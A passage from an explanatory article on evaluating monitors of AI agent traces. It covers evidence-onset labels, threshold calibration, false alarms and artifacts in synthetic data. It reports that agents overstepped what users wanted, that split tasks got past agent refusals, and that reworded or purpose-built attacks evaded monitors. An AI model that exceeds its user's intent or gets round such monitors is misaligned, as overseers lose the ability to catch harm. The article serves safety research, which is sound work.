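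Whether such flags are mistakes depends on what the company does with them. The user did ask for help with a harmful plan, and Pramod and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor has grounds for suspicion. A company looking for malicious customers would probably want the flag, but one that pays people to check whether an agent has caused damage would waste much of their time on such flags, because the agent had already stopped. The figures don't measure how many innocent users the monitor would flag.

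### How reliable are the labels and thresholds?

The interval score depends on where Claude Opus 5 placed the evidence onset, since no human labelled it. A second copy of the same model labelled 40 of the traces and chose the same message in 37. GPT-5.6 Sol, from a different developer, chose the same message in only 27, or 67.5%. With 40 traces, its true rate of agreement could plausibly be from 52% to 80%.

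The two models mostly disagreed about whether an action was harmful, not where it happened. Such disagreements can move the start of the window by several messages. Four extra messages raise the monitors' scores by 14 to 27 points, so differences of a few points between monitors mean little.

Another problem with the refusal traces is that Pramod and colleagues built them from an earlier set of labels. After relabelling, the evidence onset stayed the same in only 212 of the 548 original traces. It moved in another 294, typically to three messages later, and in the remaining 42 the model no longer found any openly harmful action.

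The choice of threshold affects the interval score even more than the labels do. The interval scores in the table above use whichever threshold gave each monitor its best result on the test data. A company can't choose that way, because it doesn't know in advance which traces are harmful. Setting the threshold on separate benign traces hardly affected recall, but it lowered Gemma's interval scores by about 12 percentage points on average. This is how the harmful traces divide at one such threshold:

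| Monitor | Early flag | Timely flag | Late flag | No flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-step | 43.5% | 33.4% | 1.4% | 21.6% |
| Whole-history, intent | 88.8% | 3.8% | 1.1% | 6.3% |
| Whole-history, action | 74.0% | 21.4% | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| Quotation | 52.0% | 37.8% | 1.9% | 8.3% |

The per-step monitor now has better timing than the action monitor, and it kept that advantage on average over 500 random choices of the separate benign traces. On Qwen3.6, the action monitor stayed slightly ahead. The per-step monitor reacts mainly to openly harmful actions, and the window starts at the first of these. Its timing is good partly because it can't detect a plan taking shape, which is also why it misses more than a fifth of the harmful traces. The interval score alone would hide this blind spot.

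There are better ways to set thresholds on separate data. If a monitor flags *k* out of *n* safe sequences, Schirmer and colleagues accept a threshold for a false-alarm limit of ε only when

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε.

Adding one to both counts allows for the small sample. Pramod and colleagues had 58 separate benign traces, so this rule would permit four flags for a 10% limit, instead of the five permitted without the correction. For a limit of one in 10,000, a company would need at least 9,999 safe sequences without any flags. *E-valuator* (2025) describes a more complex statistical test that also controls false alarms over a whole run, but Schirmer and colleagues found that it detected problems later than a simple threshold did.

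Schirmer's rule guarantees the limit only on average, and only if new traffic resembles the data used to set the threshold. Abbasi and colleagues show how much the false-positive rate can rise when the traffic differs. Their simple classifier had a rate of 19% when it knew all the tools in the test. When they hid the tools' names, as if all the tools were new, the rate rose to 66% at the same threshold.

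### Written traces and fixed attacks

Most of these measurements use traces that language models generated, which can contain accidental clues about whether a trace includes an attack. AgentDrift, a synthetic dataset that Abbasi and colleagues used, is an extreme case. The string "2026" appears in 74% of its benign training traces but in 5% of those with attacks. A classifier trained on the words in AgentDrift had an AUC of 0.999 on other AgentDrift traces and 0.520 on AgentDojo. The traces by Pramod and colleagues may also contain such clues, because Gemma was given the harmful goal when it generated the tool outputs.

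Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, but 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The gap may not be due only to whether the cases were real or synthetic, because the two sets contain different kinds of action and the real set is small.

Fixed traces also don't let the attacker respond to the monitor. Pramod and colleagues had a model reword some of the stored traces while leaving the harmful actions in place. Of 40 detected traces of each attack type, at most five then got past any monitor, and at most one got past the action monitor at its normal threshold. They contrast this with SLEIGHT-Bench, whose attacks include actions designed to avoid detection. A monitor running on Claude Opus 4.6 missed 20 of the 40 attacks in that benchmark in all ten attempts, at a 1% false-positive rate. A high score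 on fixed traces is therefore no evidence that a monitor would catch an attacker who plans around it.

### Comparisons that reveal a blind spot

A single score can't show whether a monitor or agent has understood a plan or reacted to something else. Comparing scores from two conditions is more informative, especially if the conditions differ in only one way.

| Comparison | Published example | What a large difference reveals |
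|---|---|---|
| Whole task or split task | Kothamasu and colleagues: GPT-5 refused 92.9% of whole tasks and 9.1% of split ones | The agent recognises the harm only when one request contains it |
| One step or full history | Pramod and colleagues: recall of 78.4% for the per-step monitor and 94.3% for the action monitor | Some of the evidence is in earlier steps |
| Ordinary or attack-like benign cases | Abbasi and colleagues: a classifier flagged 11.8% of ordinary traces and 38.7% of attack-like ones | The monitor reacts to a resemblance to attacks |
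| Any flag or a timely flag | Pramod and colleagues: the intent monitor's recall was 95.6% and its interval score 16.6% | The monitor flags traces before the agent commits to harm |
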